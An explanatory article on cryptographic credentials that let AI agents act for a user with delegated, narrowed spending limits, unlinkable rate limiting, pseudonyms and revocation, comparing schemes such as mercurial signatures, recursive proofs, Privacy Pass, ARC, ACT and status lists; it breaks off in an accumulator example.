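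The task credential suits Ana best if she wants to put her phone away, but someone has to issue it. If the bank issues it, the bank learns that she is about to buy a translation. If her phone issues it with an ordinary signature, as in the SD-JWT chains, every seller sees the phone's public key.

### Chains without names

A delegatable anonymous credential lets each holder issue a credential to the next. The last holder can then prove that an unbroken chain leads back to the first issuer without naming anyone in between. Ana's chain runs from her bank to her phone, then to the assistant and the translation agent, which makes the final proof for the proofreading agent. The proofreading agent still learns which bank started the chain, because it has to trust that bank's key.

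Hiding the other links matters because the issuer's identity may reveal something about the user's identity even when everything else stays secret (Crites and Lysyanskaya, 2018, *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials from Mercurial Signatures*). If Ana's assistant came from a company that supplies only one law firm, naming that company would reduce her anonymity set to the firm's staff.

Melissa Chase and Anna Lysyanskaya published the first construction in 2006, but its proofs grew at least exponentially with the length of the chain. In 2009 Belenkiy, Camenisch and colleagues reduced this to linear growth, so a chain of four links needs a proof about twice as long as a chain of two. They used proofs that a holder can randomize, which changes how the proofs look but keeps them valid. Each holder randomizes the proofs it received and adds one for its own link.

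In 2017, Jan Camenisch, Manu Drijvers and Maria Dubovitskaya published a scheme for delegating anonymous credentials. *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Mercurial Signatures With Stronger Privacy*, by Griffy, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, calls it the first practical one. The scheme supports attributes such as a spending limit, and its final proof hides the chain of delegations. But each recipient of a delegation gets the public keys, signatures and attributes of everyone earlier in the chain.

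That is a problem for Ana because the translation agent has two roles. It is a verifier when it accepts her order, and the assistant can hide the phone's key and the €60 limit from it. When the assistant then lets it hire a proofreader, the translation agent becomes a holder and receives both. A scheme for chains of agents therefore has to protect the user from the next holder as well as from the final verifier.

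### Disguising the keys with mercurial signatures

The mercurial signatures of Crites and Lysyanskaya make the delegation step anonymous too. As in an ordinary chain, the bank signs the phone's public key, the phone signs the assistant's, and so on, but anyone can change the keys and signatures into new ones that are still valid together.

Suppose the assistant's secret key consists of the numbers 3 and 5. Its public key is the pair of curve points 3·P and 5·P, where P is a fixed public point. To disguise this key, a later holder multiplies both points by the same random number, say 7, to get 21·P and 35·P. The holder then adapts two signatures to match the new pair, the phone's signature on the assistant's key and the assistant's signature on the next key. To someone who doesn't know 3 and 5, the new pair looks like any other key.

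But the company that runs the assistant knows them. If the proofreading agent shared what it received, the company could divide the first point by 3 and the second by 5. Both results would be 7·P, and this match would reveal the assistant's key. A stranger's key, such as 28·P and 63·P, would give two different points. If the company gives each customer's assistant its own key, it could then identify Ana from the key.

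Griffy and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 by using a different base point for each half of the key. The assistant's public key becomes 3·B₁ and 5·B₂, and its disguised version becomes 21·B₁ and 35·B₂. Dividing by 3 and 5 now leaves 7·B₁ and 7·B₂. Someone who doesn't know how B₁ and B₂ are related can't tell that these points have the same multiplier.

A dishonest company could try to get round this by building its key from P as before. The scheme therefore doubles the length of each key and publishes extra points, so that anyone can use a pairing check to confirm that the key uses the right bases. The setup creates secret numbers that would allow recognition again, but many parties can contribute to it in turn, and it is safe if at least one destroys their share. The privacy proof also assumes that attackers use only the standard operations on curve points and pairings.

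The proofreading agent can still count the links in the chain, because it receives one disguised key per link. The chain certifies only keys, so certifying Ana's €60 limit would require an extension that adds attributes.

### Forty-eight bytes per link

| Approach | What it hides from the final verifier | What the next holder learns about the earlier chain | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizable proofs (2009) | who the links are | its length | linear |
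| Pairing-based chain (2017) | who the links are | every key, signature and attribute | linear |
| Mercurial signatures (2018) | who the links are, though a delegator can recognize itself | its length | linear |
| Mercurial signatures with new bases (2024) | who the links are, even from delegators | its length | linear |
| Recursive proof (2026) | who the links are and how many there are | who made the last handover | constant |

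The growth in proof size is small. In a 2023 scheme by Omid Mir and colleagues, the proof contains one commitment for each delegation, plus six more points and a number. On the curve that BBS uses, each extra delegation would add 48 bytes, so the proof for a chain of three would take 512 bytes. Visible chains are also small and quick to verify. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, reports 340 to 380 bytes per delegation and verification in under a millisecond, even with five delegations.

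Researchers disagree about the anonymity of the 2023 scheme. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, classify it as strong, while Griffy and colleagues write that the anonymity fails if the first issuer works with a single delegator. This objection is serious because in Ana's chain the two could be her bank and the company that runs her assistant.

### From €60 to €12

A valid chain shows that each holder received authority from the one before. It doesn't show how much. Suppose Ana is willing to pay for proofreading separately, within the same €60 limit, and the assistant lets the translation agent spend up to €12 of her money on it. The second grant has to fit inside the first:

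| | Ana's grant to the assistant | Assistant's grant to the translation agent | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | translate, proofread | proofread | every later task is in the earlier grant |
| Limit | 6,000 cents | 1,200 cents | 1,200 ≤ 6,000 |
| Document | hash of the contract | the same hash | the hashes are equal |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 is no later than 18:00 |

Ana has to list proofreading in her own grant. If she had allowed only translation, the first check would fail, even if the assistant's decision was sensible.

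Both limits can stay hidden behind commitments, as in BBS. The assistant attaches a range proof that the first limit minus the second (6,000 − 1,200, in cents) isn't negative. If the proofreading agent charges €11, the translation agent adds a range proof that 1,200 − 1,100 isn't negative. The proofreading agent can then check that its price is within the second limit and that the second limit is within the first, without seeing either limit.

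*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) compares two ways of arranging such checks. Each agent can require a proof from the previous one, which delays every handover but leaves a detailed record of each. Alternatively, one party can combine all the comparisons into a single proof for the last agent. With Bulletproofs, a common type of range proof, the size of the combined proof grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, while the work of making it grows linearly. The combining party must also know all the hidden limits, so in Ana's chain it couldn't be the translation agent, which shouldn't learn about the €60.

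Narrowing doesn't keep the total within budget, because separate grants can still add up to more than it allows, as they can with SD-JWT. A €48 translation and two €12 proofreading grants could cost Ana €72.

### Why the last step is not enough

Suppose Ana has authorized €60, but an attacker takes over the assistant and issues the translation agent a grant for €500. The honest translation agent passes on €400 of this to the proofreading agent. If the proofreading agent checks only the last step, it accepts the grant because €400 is less than €500.

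*AAC Construction Specification* (Hasbini, 2026) describes this attack and requires every proof to go back to the user's original grant. Checking against Ana's original €60 exposes the fraud, while checking against €500 alone does not, because the attacker chose that number.

Comparing the last grant only with the first one isn't safe either. If the assistant allows €12 and the translation agent raises this to €50, the new grant is still below Ana's €60. The proof has to show that each grant is no larger than the one before it, which fails here because 50 is more than 12. Hasbini's list of checks includes the grants in between, but his worked example mentions only the comparison with the original, so a developer who copied the example could end up accepting the €50 grant.

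His chain check also compares only the scope of each grant, meaning its permitted actions and resources. A price limit would fit better among what he calls boundaries, such as a ban on forwarding confidential messages. The specification checks a proposed action against boundaries but doesn't require later grants to keep the boundaries set by earlier ones. A developer would have to add that rule for Ana's order.

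### A proof that the last proof was valid

Wang and colleagues check every step without making anyone carry the chain. Verifying a proof is itself a calculation, so a circuit can include it. Each new proof can therefore establish that the previous proof was valid and that the latest step followed the rules. For Ana, this would work as follows:

1. The bank signs a commitment to the phone's public key and Ana's rights, and makes the first proof.
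2. The phone signs a new commitment to the assistant's key and its narrower rights. It proves that the bank's proof is valid, that its own signature is valid and that the new rights fit inside the old ones.
3. The assistant does the same for the translation agent, starting from the phone's proof.
4. The translation agent proves to the proofreading agent that it has the secret key for the latest commitment and that its rights cover the request.

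After step 3, the translation agent has only its own key and rights, the latest commitment and one proof. It can identify the assistant as the source of its €12 grant, but the credential doesn't reveal the €60 limit, the phone's key or the number of earlier links. The attack with the €500 grant fails at step 3, because the compromised assistant can't make a valid proof that €500 is within the €60 limit.

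Wang and colleagues built two prototypes, one with the proof system Halo2 and one with Plonky2, and tested chains of up to 16 delegations on a desktop computer:

| | Halo2 | Plonky2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final proof | 7.3 KB | 157.9 KB |
| Verification | 35 to 37 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Adding one delegation | 4.4 to 4.8 s | 1.03 s |
| Designed to resist quantum computers | no | yes |

The recursive design's figures didn't grow with the length of the chain. But the 2023 scheme's proof would reach the same 7.3 kilobytes only after about 145 delegations, so Ana would choose the recursive design for its privacy, not to save space.

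In a separate test with 16 processor threads, making the final proof took about 0.95 seconds in one configuration and 1.8 to 1.9 seconds in another. In the slower configuration, a conventional proof over the whole stored chain was faster for up to two delegations, the length of Ana's chain. The test used an eight-bit value for rights, but a limit of 6,000 cents needs 13 bits and a numerical comparison.

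These measurements come from prototypes on one machine, and the paper is a preprint. Its security theorems assume that anyone who makes a valid final proof must know a complete valid chain, even after seeing many other proofs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual security of a single proof doesn't guarantee this. They describe the 128-bit setting for Plonky2 as a nominal target. The Plonky2 version also needs a special hash-based signature for every delegation. The security chips in today's phones commonly make ECDSA signatures instead, so Ana's delegation key would probably have to be kept in ordinary memory. The design has no way to revoke a credential.

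### Hasbini's sealed receipts

*Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026) aims to hide the contents of an authorization as well as the names in the delegation chain. The user signs a receipt for each delegation. The body of the receipt, which lists the permitted actions, limits and times, stays private, but the receiving agent sees a hash of the body and the signatures on it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the hidden body permits the requested action and that the chain traces back to the user's grant, with authority narrowing along the way. The receiving agent checks the signatures outside the proof because verifying them inside a circuit would take a lot of computation.

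The design would hide Ana's €60 limit from the proofreading agent, but it wouldn't make her anonymous. The public part of the receipt includes the user's signature, the number of an entry in a public log and a reference to the user's public key. If Ana signs all her receipts with the same key, companies can use it to link her orders, as they can with a reused SD-JWT. The hash also stays the same each time the assistant uses the receipt. When the translation agent passes authority on, the proofreading agent sees the hash of every earlier receipt and can count the links in the chain.

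The hash might not even hide the limit completely, because the fields Hasbini lists for the receipt's body don't include a random salt. Someone who knew the other fields could find the limit by guessing.

Hasbini's performance figures are estimates. His worked example gives about 0.81 seconds to make a proof, a size of 142 kilobytes and roughly 50 milliseconds to verify it, and he labels the time and size as illustrative. He gives the general range for proofs as 50 to 150 kilobytes in one place and 100 to 200 in another. When he published both documents on his website in May 2026, the reference implementation was unfinished and he was still inviting reviewers. He also hadn't settled how a proof would show that nobody had revoked the receipt, although the circuit includes that check.

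## How can a service limit or exclude a user it cannot identify?

The unlinkability that protects Ana also protects people who abuse a service. Suppose the translation company gives free quotes, and its agent has to read each document to set a price. One customer of Ana's agent platform sends 50,000 documents overnight and orders nothing. If the requests can't be linked, the company can't tell them apart from requests by the platform's honest customers. It has to either tolerate the abuse or block everyone on the platform, including Ana.

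In the blog post *Anonymous credentials* (2025), Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, expects this problem to grow. Websites often block the source of an attack, and they tell visitors apart by network address and small differences between browsers and devices. Agents on one platform share a small range of addresses and run on the same software and hardware, so these signals no longer separate one user from another. Cloudflare instead proposes limiting each user's requests with credentials that don't identify the user.

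### Privacy Pass tokens

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, works like a book of identical tickets. The agent platform checks Ana's login and allows her, for example, 100 tokens an hour. An issuer signs each token without seeing it:

1. Ana's assistant picks a random 32-byte number, which serves as the token's nullifier, and disguises it.
2. The issuer signs the disguised number.
3. The assistant removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
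4. With each request, the assistant sends one nullifier and its signature. The translation company checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't seen the nullifier before.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature algorithm, shows how this is possible. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The nullifier is 5, and the assistant multiplies it by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7. The issuer raises 7 to its secret power, which is also 7, and gets 28. The assistant divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, the nullifier.

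The issuer saw only the disguised number, 7. Multiplying a nullifier of 10 by 16³ would also have given 7, so the issuer can't work out which token it signed, however powerful its computers are.

Cloudflare identifies three drawbacks. Every token needs its own signature, the assistant can't safely use one token at two companies because they could compare nullifiers, and nobody can cancel a token once it has been issued. The scheme also relies on the platform to enforce the limit. If the platform hands out too many tokens, the issuer can stop trusting it, but that again punishes all the platform's users.

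### ARC's numbered uses

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the book of tickets with one credential that the assistant can use a fixed number of times. In *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026) specify how the assistant makes each use unlinkable to the others and to the credential's issue. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, gives the formula for the tag that stops reuse:

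T = H(context) ÷ (k + n)

Here k is a secret number in the credential, n is the number of the use, and H turns the context, such as the translation company's web address, into a point on an elliptic curve. The assistant sends the tag T with a zero-knowledge proof that it computed T using the k from a valid credential. If the limit is 1,000, n can run from 0 to 999, so the assistant can make 1,000 different tags for the translation company, and a 1,001st request would have to repeat one.

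Another company's address gives 1,000 new tags, and the two companies can't match their tags with each other. The assistant can also send many requests at once, because no use depends on the one before.

According to *IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (Trouton, 2025), whether the company should see n was still under discussion in July 2025. If n is visible and the assistant counts upwards, a request with n = 700 followed a minute later by one with n = 701 probably comes from the same user. Choosing the numbers in random order reduces the risk that the company can link requests this way.

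ARC can't exclude a user before they reach the limit. A quantum computer could also undo its privacy by calculating k + n from each tag. These sums have about 77 digits, so two that differ by less than 1,000 almost certainly contain the same k. A company could save tags now and link them once it had such a computer.

The Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025 (IETF, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025) but stopped work on standardising it in July 2026. The group stopped because it had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

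Patton presented one candidate in May. It derives the tags from a random polynomial, a formula with about as many secret numbers as the credential has uses. Uses within the limit would then stay unlinkable even to someone with a quantum computer. But the computation grows in proportion to the limit, so he considers the method unsuitable for high limits.

### ACT's hidden balance

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a balance that only the user knows. Suppose the translation company gives each customer 100 credits and charges one credit per page for a quote. To price Ana's 12-page contract:

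1. The assistant sends the token's nullifier and a proof that its hidden balance is at least 12.
2. The company checks the proof and makes sure that the nullifier is new.
3. The company signs a new token with 12 credits fewer and a new hidden nullifier.

The company can subtract 12 from the committed balance without opening the commitment, so it never learns that the balance fell from 100 to 88. A BBS verifier can subtract a price from a committed spending limit in the same way. As with BBS, a quantum computer could forge new tokens but couldn't link old ones.

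A service can charge more credits when a request looks suspicious, and it can exclude the sender by refusing to sign a new token. The sender can't reuse the old token because the service has recorded its nullifier. However, the service has to decide during the request. If it discovers a day later that a customer paid with a stolen card, it can't tell which token to refuse.

The assistant also has to wait for each new token before it can make the next request. If a request takes two seconds, asking 40 companies that share one issuer takes 80 seconds.

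ACT is less advanced as a standard than ARC was. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), which defines the Privacy Pass version of ACT, was an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

### Why the issuer and verifier share a key

In ARC and the basic version of ACT, the verifier repeats part of the issuer's calculation with the secret key and compares the results. This avoids the pairing that lets anyone check a BBS proof with the issuer's public key.

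Anyone who can check such a credential can therefore also create one. The agent platform can't let an independent translation company verify its credentials without also letting the company issue them. Cloudflare can use the schemes because it handles traffic for many websites and can both issue and check credentials itself, but a website outside its network couldn't check a credential that Cloudflare issued.

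*Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a working draft by Schlesinger and Katz (2026), adds a second version of ACT that uses pairings and whose tokens anyone could verify. Cloudflare notes that public verification requires more resources.

### 1,000 uses, measured

In October 2025 Cloudflare published measurements for ARC, ACT and two types of Privacy Pass token. One uses RSA, as in the example above. The other, VOPRF, is faster, but only the issuer can check it. Multiplying the measurements out to 1,000 uses gives these totals:

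| | RSA tokens | VOPRF tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue | 2.69 s | 0.099 s | 0.0013 s | 0.0003 s |
| Server time to verify | 0.037 s | 0.057 s | 0.74 s | 1.79 s |
| Data exchanged at issue | 512 KB | 64 KB | 0.7 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Data exchanged in use | 300 KB | 96 KB | 288 KB | 2,008 KB |

Issuing one ARC credential is about 70 times faster than issuing 1,000 VOPRF tokens. But ARC takes longer to verify, so the server's total time is 0.74 seconds for ARC and 0.16 seconds for VOPRF. ACT takes longest to verify because each use includes a proof about the balance and a new token.

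Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens still take less server time overall. Its figures support this for VOPRF but not for RSA, which takes more server time than VOPRF, ARC or ACT. The argument for ARC and ACT therefore depends more on what they can do than on speed.

Cloudflare also built a demonstration with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of giving AI agents access to outside tools. One tool, `act-issue`, gives the agent three credits at an imaginary pizzeria. Another, `act-redeem`, spends one to fetch the menu. Before issuing credits, the pizzeria could require a login or make the agent's computer solve a time-consuming puzzle. Cloudflare's staff called the tools by hand, using an early version of ACT. The demonstration shows that credits can be issued and redeemed through ordinary tool calls, but it didn't test the scheme with thousands of agents or against a determined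 attacker.

### One costly proof, many cheap ones

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, avoid sharing a key between companies by having each website issue its own ARC credentials. Someone still has to stop a bot from collecting a new credential every minute, so the draft adds an attester, which vets bots and gives each a signed attestation:

1. The bot registers with an attester, which might check that its operator is a registered company or owns a domain name.
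2. At a new website, the bot uses Longfellow-ZK, Google's general proof system, to prove that it has an attestation without showing it.
3. The proof includes a nullifier derived for that website and the current time window. A second proof in the same window would have the same nullifier, so the website rejects it.
4. The website issues an ARC credential, which the bot uses for its requests.

At the speed and size measured on a phone, 1,000 Longfellow proofs would take 680 seconds to verify and take up 300 megabytes. One proof followed by 1,000 uses of ARC would take about 1.4 seconds and take up about 0.6 megabytes. These totals combine measurements of different programs on different machines, so they show only the scale of the difference.

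The draft's examples of vetting are suited to companies that run bots, not individual users. If Ana's platform registered as a single bot, all its customers would share one limit, and the customer with 50,000 documents could use it up. For the service to limit each customer separately, the platform or a bank would have to give each of them an attestation.

Rescorla and Barnes accept that a website can't keep a list of allowed or banned bots, or audit what one bot has done. They say this is intentional, because websites could otherwise discriminate against particular bots. A website can stop accepting an attester, but that affects everyone the attester has vetted. More attesters with narrower policies would give websites finer control, but each attester would have a smaller anonymity set.

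Two bots that use different websites can also pool their allowances, and an operator can register repeatedly if registration takes little money or effort. The April 2026 draft has not had significant security analysis. It doesn't strictly depend on ARC, but it needs a replacement for ARC now that the working group has abandoned it.

### Mozilla's PACT

Mozilla published a sketch of Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) in June 2026. It starts from the premise that a limit works only if it applies to something scarce. If a company allows 100 quotes per email address, someone with 500 addresses can request 50,000. If each address also needs a €5 subscription, requesting that many costs €2,500.

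Apple's existing tokens use the device as the scarce resource, which Mozilla opposes because it gives manufacturers control over who can use the web. PACT would let many organizations vouch for users:

- An Anchor, such as a newspaper to which Ana subscribes, gives her single-use Endorsements.
- A Moderator, which may be the translation company itself, exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential. It learns only that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it accepts.
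- The Credential contains a hidden balance, as in ACT. The Moderator raises the balance after good behaviour and lowers it after bad behaviour, and it can refuse to return an updated Credential.

Mozilla proposes that an AI agent could carry its user's Credentials, which would make the user answerable for the agent's behaviour. The translation company could then limit Ana's assistant just as it limits Ana. But if hostile text made the assistant send spam, Ana could lose access to every service that uses the same Moderator. Alternatively, the agent's operator could run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents.

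Hiding the Anchor also makes the Moderator's job harder. It can't give more starting credit to a bank's customer than to someone with a free email account, because the amount would reveal the Anchor. It also can't see directly which Anchor is vouching for spammers. Mozilla suggests privacy-preserving statistics that show the share of abuse from each Anchor without showing who used it. PACT has no finished specification, and Mozilla acknowledges that the whole system still needs rigorous analysis.

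The designs therefore give services different amounts of control:

| Design | How a service can exclude one user | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | only by waiting for the tokens to run out | cancelling tokens, deny lists, auditing |
| ARC | only by waiting for the uses to run out | cancelling credentials, deny lists, auditing |
| ACT | by refusing to return a token | later bans, simultaneous requests, auditing |
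| Anonymous Bot Authentication | it can't, though an attester can refuse to register a bot | allow lists, deny lists, auditing |
| PACT | by refusing to return a Credential | later bans, auditing, knowing which Anchor vouched for the user |

### A different pseudonym for each company

A company that wants to ban a customer for something it discovers later has to recognize that customer. Kalos and Bernstein make this possible with an extension of BBS that gives Ana a separate pseudonym at each company. In its simplest form, her phone calculates

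pseudonym = x · H(context)

where x is a secret number on her phone and the context is again the company's address. She gets the same pseudonym every time she returns to the translation company. If she buys a train ticket, the railway receives a different one, and the two companies can't practically tell that both came from x. A zero-knowledge proof shows that she used the secret that the bank had signed, so she can't invent a new one after a ban.

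The bank signs x without seeing it. Ana's phone supplies one part of x, hidden in a commitment, and the bank adds a random part. The random part prevents someone who has stolen another customer's part from copying that customer's pseudonyms. The bank can't trace Ana by her pseudonyms because it doesn't know the phone's part.

If a translation company discovers that a customer committed fraud, it can put the customer's pseudonym on a deny list and reject their next order. But the bank that issues the credentials normally adds a new random part to the secret in each one, so a banned customer who obtained a replacement could return under a new pseudonym. To make a ban last, the bank must limit replacements or keep the old secret when it reissues a credential.

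In return, Ana gives up some privacy, because the company can now link the contract she had translated in March with the doctor's letter in May. She could limit this by agreeing on a context that includes the month, but then bans would also expire every month. Her phone must check the context either way, because two companies that used the same context would receive the same pseudonym.

A quantum computer could calculate x from a single pseudonym, then find Ana's pseudonyms at other companies. To prevent this, Kalos and Bernstein let the phone combine several secrets in a polynomial, much as Patton does for ARC. The pseudonyms should stay unlinkable if the phone has more secrets than there are companies pooling their records, though the draft still lacks a security proof of this. Protecting against 39 such companies would require 40 secrets, which at 32 bytes each take up 1,280 bytes of every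 proof the phone sends.

### Identity escrow

A company that knows a fraudster only by a pseudonym can ban them but cannot sue them. Identity escrow adds a named party that can reveal the user's identity. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 anonymous credential system offered this as an option. In a typical design, Ana's phone encrypts her account number so that only the escrow agent can read it. The phone then proves to the translation company, in zero knowledge, that the encrypted number is the one in her bank credential. The company keeps the encrypted number and asks the escrow agent to decrypt it if there is a serious dispute.

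Kalos and Bernstein describe a related way to monitor buyers, using a hypothetical example about hazardous chemicals. Each buyer uses a different pseudonym with each seller, so the sellers can't compare their customers, but gives a monitor the secret behind the pseudonyms. The sellers report every purchase to the monitor, which can see if one buyer is stockpiling. This gives the monitor far more power than opening one encrypted number would, because it can follow all of a buyer's purchases without waiting for a complaint.

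Escrow makes the most sense where a single use can do great harm. Banning a buyer after the first purchase would help little if they had already bought enough of a chemical to make a bomb. Escrow can also protect honest users who would otherwise have to give their names to every seller.

However, unlinkability would then depend on the escrow agent as well as on mathematics, and the agent's employees might misuse the key. A thief who copied the key could unmask every past customer whose encrypted data had leaked, and a government could order the agent to do the same. Splitting the key between several organizations helps against a thief or a dishonest employee, but less against a government that has power over all of them. If the encryption relied on elliptic curves, a quantum computer could also decrypt old records, which would remove the lasting privacy of a BBS proof.

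Escrow also creates a risk of blaming the wrong person. If an attacker controls a user's AI agent, escrow still identifies the user, because the agent uses their credential.

For a €48 translation, the risks of escrow outweigh the benefit, because a court could already trace Ana through her bank's record of the payment. Escrow would be more useful for free services, but rate limits usually control abuse there with less loss of privacy.

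### A limit is not an approval

A rate token shows that its holder belongs to an accepted group and hasn't reached a limit. The customer with 50,000 documents may have perfectly valid tokens for the first 100. They don't show that Ana wanted a translation or was willing to pay €48, and an assistant acting on hostile instructions can spend them as easily as one acting on hers. Her grant proves approval but doesn't protect the free service before a purchase. She can combine the two:

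1. Her phone makes one zero-knowledge proof that she has an account with an accepted bank. It includes a nullifier for the translation company and the current month.
2. The company checks that the nullifier is new and issues 100 ACT credits to her assistant. Because the company will also verify the credits, it doesn't have to share its secret key.
3. The assistant spends 12 credits on a quote for the contract and receives a signed offer of €48.
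4. The assistant presents proof of Ana's grant, made for this company and this offer.
5. The translation agent checks the grant and starts work.

This follows Rescorla and Barnes's plan but uses ACT instead of ARC, though nobody has specified the combination. Step 1 happens once a month at each company, and the assistant needs Ana's grant only if it accepts an offer.

The quotes Ana turns down stay unlinkable whatever proof the assistant presents in step 4, but reusing an SD-JWT would still make her orders linkable to each other. Someone who steals only the credits can use up Ana's quotes for the month but can't buy anything in her name.

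## How is an authorization withdrawn without tracking its user?

A thief who copies the assistant's private key along with Ana's grant can place orders until the grant expires or sellers learn to refuse it. Sellers can refuse it only if they can tell it apart from other grants, but any value that identifies one grant can also be used to track its user.

### A closed account, a change of mind and a stolen key

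The bank may close Ana's account, Ana may decide to hire a human translator, or a thief may break into the assistant. The news has to reach different people in each case:

| Event | Who acts | Who must learn of it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cancels Ana's credential | the bank | every company that might accept the credential | often within a day, or at once if an impostor has it |
| Ana withdraws the assistant's grant | Ana | the assistant, the permitted sellers and any agents they have hired | before the next order |
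| A thief copies the assistant's key | Ana or the assistant's operator | every company that might accept a grant naming that key | within minutes |

If Ana changes her mind, an honest assistant can stop acting for her. After a theft, the sellers themselves have to refuse the key in every grant that names it, because the thief won't stop using it.

The bank doesn't need to know that Ana has changed her mind, and knowing would tell it something about how she uses her assistant. *PRETTINESS* (2026), a design for managing personal attributes, hides a user's cancellation from the issuer by creating two revocation tokens for each credential, one that only the issuer can cancel and one that only the user can cancel.

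### Fifteen minutes or a day

The simplest method is to let authority run out quickly. Verifiers already check the expiry time, so they don't have to look anything up, and nobody learns where Ana shops. But a stolen key keeps working until the grant expires. Suppose a thief copies it just after Ana's phone has signed a grant, then places a €60 order every five minutes with sellers that don't compare records:

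| | 15-minute grants | 24-hour grants |
|---|---|---|
| Orders before expiry | 3 | 288 |
| Possible loss | €180 | €17,280 |
| Renewals for continuous use | 96 a day | 1 a day |
| Signatures for a million such users | 1,111 a second | 12 a second |

If thefts happen at random moments, the average loss is half as large. A bank that tracks the total spent under a grant could stop the thief sooner in either case.

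The signing load matters most when one company signs for all its users. If each user's phone signs its own grants, the load is spread out, but the phone has to be on and may ask for a fingerprint each time. Ana needs renewals only while the assistant is working, so a two-hour search for a translator takes eight. Short grants also depend on accurate clocks. A seller whose clock is five minutes slow gives the thief 20 minutes instead of 15.

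### A question the issuer can record

A verifier can check whether a credential has been withdrawn by sending its number to the issuer, but the issuer then learns where and when its customer used the credential. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, compare this to the issuer of a driving licence learning that the licence holder has just entered a bar.

Ana's phone could instead ask the bank and attach its signed answer to the presentation, a method called stapling. The bank would learn that she was about to use her credential, but not where. The translation agent would have to accept an answer that was a few minutes old.

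*Do You Need a Receipt?* (Edalatnejad, Faust and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides even which credential is being checked. The user obtains a certificate for one record in a database, and the servers that hold the database don't learn which record. The prototype responded in under a second with more than a billion credentials, at an online cost of $2.50 per server for a million queries. If a million users each made 40 queries a day, each server would cost about $100 a day. The method shares its calculations among several servers, and such methods usually stop protecting privacy if too many of the servers collude. Ana would therefore depend on the organizations that run the servers to stay independent.

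### One bit per credential

A status list avoids individual questions by publishing the answers for everyone. The bank gives Ana's credential a position in a long string of bits, say 58,213, where 0 means valid and 1 means cancelled. It writes the position and the list's web address into the credential. The translation agent then does the following:

1. It checks the credential's signature and expiry date.
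2. It downloads the list, or takes out a recent copy, and checks the list's own signature and expiry date.
3. It decompresses the list and reads the bit at position 58,213. If the list is too short to have that position, it rejects the credential.

The bank can see that the translation company downloaded the list but not which bit it read.

At one bit per credential, a list for a million users takes 125 kB. If each user has 30 single-use copies of a credential, the list grows to 3.75 MB, because each copy needs its own position to keep the copies from being linked. If each user has 280 copies, which a busy assistant might use in a week, the list would take 35 MB.

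The list compresses well because nearly all its bits are 0. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), the IETF's version of the method, gives a compressed size of about 14 kB for a million entries if the issuer has cancelled 1% of them. At that rate, the 3.75 MB list would shrink to about 0.4 MB. The bank can also split it into smaller lists, so a company downloads only the ones it needs.

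Companies save copies of the list, so they learn late that a credential has been cancelled. Suppose the bank publishes a new list at midnight and noon and tells companies to keep each copy for 12 hours. The translation agent downloads the midnight list at 11:59 and uses it until 23:59. If the bank cancelled a credential at 00:01, the agent would accept it for almost 24 hours. The agent can halve this delay by counting the 12 hours from when the bank published the list. Even a 12-hour delay is much too long if a key has been stolen. The bank could publish every five minutes, but each company would then have to download the list up to 288 times a day.

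### Position 58,213 is a serial number

The list hides Ana from the bank, but the translation agent must know her position to read the right bit. Looker and colleagues acknowledge that the combination of address and position is unique and therefore traceable. If Ana's phone showed position 58,213 along with a BBS proof, two companies could match her orders by that number even though BBS hides the signature, and the bank could look up whose number it was.

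An SD-JWT loses less privacy by carrying a position, because its signature is already traceable. If each copy has its own position and Ana uses each copy only once, the positions don't give companies a new way to link her orders. But cancellation can still link them, because when the bank cancels all 30 of her copies, 30 bits change in the same update. A company that had saved the positions from two of her orders would see both bits change together and could guess that the orders came from one customer.

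A company that keeps a position can also keep checking it. Months after the translation, it could find out that Ana's bank had cancelled her credential or that her employer had suspended her. Longley and colleagues suggest replacing credentials regularly, for example every three months, with a new position each time. *zkRevoke* (Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with tokens that change each period. The holder chooses how long a verifier can keep checking, but two presentations that cover the same period can still be linked.

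A dishonest bank could track its customers by giving each one a separate list and filling the other positions with dummy entries. Every download would then reveal to the bank whose credential a company was checking. A company with many customers might notice that 1,000 credentials came with 1,000 different lists, but Ana's phone can check only her own. Even with an honest bank, credentials on one list may expire at very different times, a problem Sporny has acknowledged. As the others expire, the group that hides Ana gets smaller.

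Both list formats are ready to use. W3C made its format a finished standard, which it calls a Recommendation, in May 2025. The IETF has approved the June 2026 version of its format, which was in final editing before publication.

### Proving that a hidden credential is still valid

Ana's phone can keep the position secret by proving in zero knowledge that nobody has cancelled her credential. It can do this with an accumulator, which combines many numbers into a single value. According to *Analysis of Revocation Strategies for Anonymous Idemix Credentials*, this value stays the same size however many numbers it includes, and each number has a witness, data that proves it is included.

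Suppose the bank has three customers, whose credentials contain the numbers 2, 3 and 5, and Ana's number is 3. In a simplified version of one common type:

1. The bank multiplies the numbers to get 30 and publishes 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.
2. Ana's witness leaves out her own number, so it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Raising it to the power of 3 gives the published value.
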